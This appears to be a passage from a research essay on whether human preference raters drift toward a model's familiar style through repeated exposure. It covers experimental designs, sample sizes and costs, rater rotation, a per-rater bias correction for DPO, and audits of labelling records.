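In a direct test, the researcher would recruit both newcomers and raters with months of experience on the model, then randomly assign the people in each category to one of three groups. One group reads 100 answers from the current model, another reads 100 answers to the same prompts from a different model, and the third spends the same time on unrelated work. Everyone then judges the same pairs of responses to new prompts. Each pair contains one response typical of the current model and one typical of the other, with sides shuffled and version names hidden.

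The drift is the share of choices for the current model's typical response in the first group minus the share in the third. The group that reads the other model's answers helps separate a preference for one model's habits from general learning about the task. If contrast or fatigue is stronger than familiarity, raters in each reading group should become less likely to choose responses typical of the model they read. The comparison comes before any model is trained, so the KL penalty and reward-model errors can't affect the result.

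Results from the experienced raters are harder to interpret. These raters may have stayed because they liked the model, so a plain comparison with newcomers would mix the effect of exposure with self-selection. They have also already read thousands of answers, so another 100 may add little. A null result among them would therefore be weaker evidence against an exposure effect than a null result among newcomers.

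Each round should use the same pool of pairs, so that a change in raters' choices can't come from a change in the responses. No rater should see the same pair twice, because they might remember their earlier choice. The researcher would also have to reassess which response in each pair is more typical of the current model, since a response that was typical in week one may be unusual by week five.

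Single choices on such pairs would be noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged a pair again after three days favoured the same response about 74% of the time when they had strongly preferred it, but only 59% of the time when they had slightly preferred it. Averages can be much steadier. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare the same pairs of responses with and without an advertising label. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the preferences estimated from each half nearly matched, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966.

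In a second stage, researchers could train a separate policy on each group's labels, using the same reference policy and β. This would show how much of any drift remains after training, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

### How many comparisons it would take

Suppose unexposed raters choose the typical response 50% of the time and exposed raters choose it 53% of the time. For independent choices, the number of comparisons needed in each group is

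$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The result is about 4,400. Detecting a drift of 3.7 points, the middle estimate for pairs that differ in resemblance, would take 2,900, but detecting the low estimate of 0.8 points would take about 61,000. An experiment designed to detect a drift of three points could therefore easily miss a drift of one point.

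Choices by the same rater aren't independent, because some people simply like the model's style more than others do. The standard correction, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to raters who share working conditions, also works for repeated labels from one person. It multiplies the sample by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. A ρ of 0.01 means that raters' own rates of choosing the typical response vary with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. At 0.05, the standard deviation is about 11 points.

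| Labels per rater | Comparisons per group if ρ = 0.01 | Raters per group | Comparisons per group if ρ = 0.05 | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,400 | 4,400 | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| 10 | 4,700 | 475 | 6,300 | 630 |
| 50 | 6,500 | 130 | 15,000 | 300 |
| 200 | 13,000 | 65 | 47,700 | 240 |

Nobody has measured ρ for this kind of choice. If it is near 0.05, asking each rater for 200 labels instead of 50 would reduce each group by only about 60 people and more than triple the number of labels. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per label, three groups with 50 labels per rater would cost $45,000 to $450,000, plus the cost of reading time. That is within the budget of the smaller labelling contracts he describes, although getting separate results for newcomers and experienced raters would double the cost.

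Long tests can also make the groups more alike. A newcomer in the unexposed group who judges 50 pairs has read 50 of the current model's typical responses by the end. If people get used to a style quickly, the first ten choices may be the most informative.

### Changing what raters see and who they are

Hiding version names is the easiest precaution, and it prevents raters from favouring a response because they expect the new version to be better. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, labelled the two videos only A and B, shuffled their sides for every pair, and did not tell annotators how many models there were. But its seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on six models, nearly 400 per annotator, so they had many chances to recognise a model by its style.

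Rotating raters would limit how used to one style each rater gets. There is no direct evidence that it reduces drift, and the steady choices of OpenAI's summarisation labelers suggest it may not always be necessary. Newcomers also need training and time to get good at the job. Moving experienced raters between models would preserve their general skills, though it may not help much if the models write alike. A cheaper option is to keep the regular raters and send a small random sample of each batch to people who haven't worked on that model. Growing disagreement between the two groups would be a useful warning, though it wouldn't prove that exposure was the cause.

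Responses from outside the current model let raters choose something it would never write, but they can also increase the effect of exposure bias. Suppose this bias adds 0.4 points to the rating of a response that fully resembles earlier outputs, and proportionally less for partial resemblance. Two responses from the current model, with resemblances of 0.8 and 0.7, then differ by only 0.04 points because of the bias. If an outside response with a resemblance of 0.3 replaces the second, the difference becomes 0.2. The resulting labels could move the model somewhere new, but each may lean further toward the old style. Outside responses also give the reward model less information about the current policy's mistakes.

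The evidence for training raters is stronger, though it doesn't come from text. In the driving-game study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught some people to compare routes by total score and others by how far each route fell short of the best possible play. With ten people per group, both kinds of training brought choices in that game closer to the rule taught. When people were trained in one game and tested in another, only the total-score rule carried over. The researchers suspect that the shortfall rule, which was harder, tired people out. Even when people followed the total-score rule, the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor play.

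For preference labels, the most useful instruction might be to compare A directly with B, not with the answers raters are used to. If raters could follow it, loss aversion would no longer favour the old version. Changing the question's wording would take almost no effort, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording influenced choices in some of their settings. But warnings have failed to reduce numerical anchoring, so a developer should test the instruction before relying on it.

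Asking raters how much the difference between two responses matters could also reduce bias. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected more than 25,000 judgments from five labelers of how much they would pay to go from one response to another. The labelers said these judgments took 6% to 10% longer than ordinary choices. Training on the amounts gives less weight to near-ties, where a small exposure effect can most easily decide the label. But the question makes one response the starting point, and loss aversion depends on having a starting point. If that response always came from the old version, the method could itself create this bias.

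### Correcting the labels afterwards

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a bias term for each rater to direct preference optimisation. The developer names an attribute, such as being the longer response, and the method assumes that rater k chooses A over B with probability

$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)+\theta_k[\delta(A)-\delta(B)]\big)$$

δ is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_k is how many extra points the rater gives a response that has it. The formula is almost the same as the one for resemblance to earlier outputs, with a separate weight for each rater. Training estimates the weights along with the policy. They can be negative, so the developer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias beforehand, unlike with the correction for sequential scores.

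Ferrara and colleagues first tested the correction on simulated raters whose biases they had chosen. Each response ended with a signature, and most of the simulated raters favoured names associated with women. Ordinary direct preference optimisation raised the share of such names from about half to 96%. Across two models and two kinds of name bias, the correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift. They then used labels from 227 real annotators. Ordinary training made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the correction removed about half of that increase. It is hard to say whether half is the right amount, since people sometimes have good reasons to prefer a longer answer.

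The main limitation is that if every rater gives pond answers an extra 0.3 points, the labels look exactly as they would if pond answers were 0.3 points better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels can determine the differences between raters' biases, provided that enough raters have judged pairs in common, but never the average bias. Because the average is unknown, their method by default keeps the attribute as common as it was in the reference policy. This is sensible for many biases but awkward for attachment to the current model, because the reference policy is often that model or close to it. The correction would then preserve the old rate of pond answers even when unbiased raters wanted fewer.

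Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the average from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. Raters randomly assigned to see no earlier outputs could serve as that group here. They might have other biases, but subtracting their average θ from that of exposed raters would estimate the effect of exposure, in points. The labels can determine this difference because it is between raters.

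The developer must also specify the right attribute to correct. A score for how typical a response is of the current model might work, but nobody has tried it. Correcting only one attribute can make another worse. In the same experiments, an older length correction at its published strength cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with formatting such as headings and bold text from 58% in the reference model to 70%.

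### Checking existing records

Data from labelling projects may already contain some evidence of drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for changes in raters' judgment caused by stress, and parts of it would also suit a study of exposure to a model's earlier outputs. They would look for preferences that shift during a session, or that change in many raters at once after a new model version or rating guide. If labels stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the version and the guide, their hypothesis that stress changes raters' judgment would be weaker.

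The necessary records are often missing. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater ID. They rarely show what the rater had read before. Developers could log this with little effort, since the labelling software already displays the text.

Even with complete logs, the effect of exposure would be hard to separate from that of model version, because both increase over time. A rater in week five has read more than in week one and is also judging a newer model, so an analysis that accounts for version may remove most of the exposure effect. Fixed test pairs would help, as would staggering raters' start dates so that people with different amounts of exposure judge the same version.

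The proposal includes a pilot that measures emotional style in the outputs of three training stages of an open model. The pilot would test whether the measures are reliable, but not whether raters' experience had any effect. The audit itself is still a plan and has no results.

### When earlier outputs make raters better

Removing earlier outputs can also remove what raters have correctly learned from them. A rater who has read 500 answers may know that the model's answers often contain a mistake when they open confidently, while a newcomer may be impressed by the confidence. If experienced raters choose differently for that reason, the developer should want to keep the difference.

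Studies of users show that learning can be hard to separate from habit. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot slightly more useful over repeated sessions, whether or not it was personalised to them. In *PAIR* (2026), average helpfulness ratings of a conversational agent rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. One participant couldn't tell whether the system had improved or she had got better at using it. Another shared less with it after getting repetitive advice. Paid raters who judge other people's prompts have less chance to improve their own prompting, but they can still learn which mistakes to look for.

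It also matters who will use the model. Most people who use a chatbot daily have read many of its answers, so a rater who has read none represents them poorly. In the month-long study of relationship-seeking AI, early ratings overestimated how engaging people would find it later. A developer who relied only on newcomers might train a model toward a style that appeals to people only at first. Experienced raters may be better at judging whether a style's appeal will last, though newcomers may be better placed to tell whether a change from that style is worth trying.

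Raters need the earlier turns of a conversation to understand a follow-up question, so hiding those turns would be a mistake.

If the two groups of raters disagree, the developer could train a policy on each group's labels and randomly assign each user to one of the two policies for a month. Users' later choices would still reflect what they had become used to, so the test should also include a measure of quality that doesn't depend on their preferences, such as whether children can explain the answer back.
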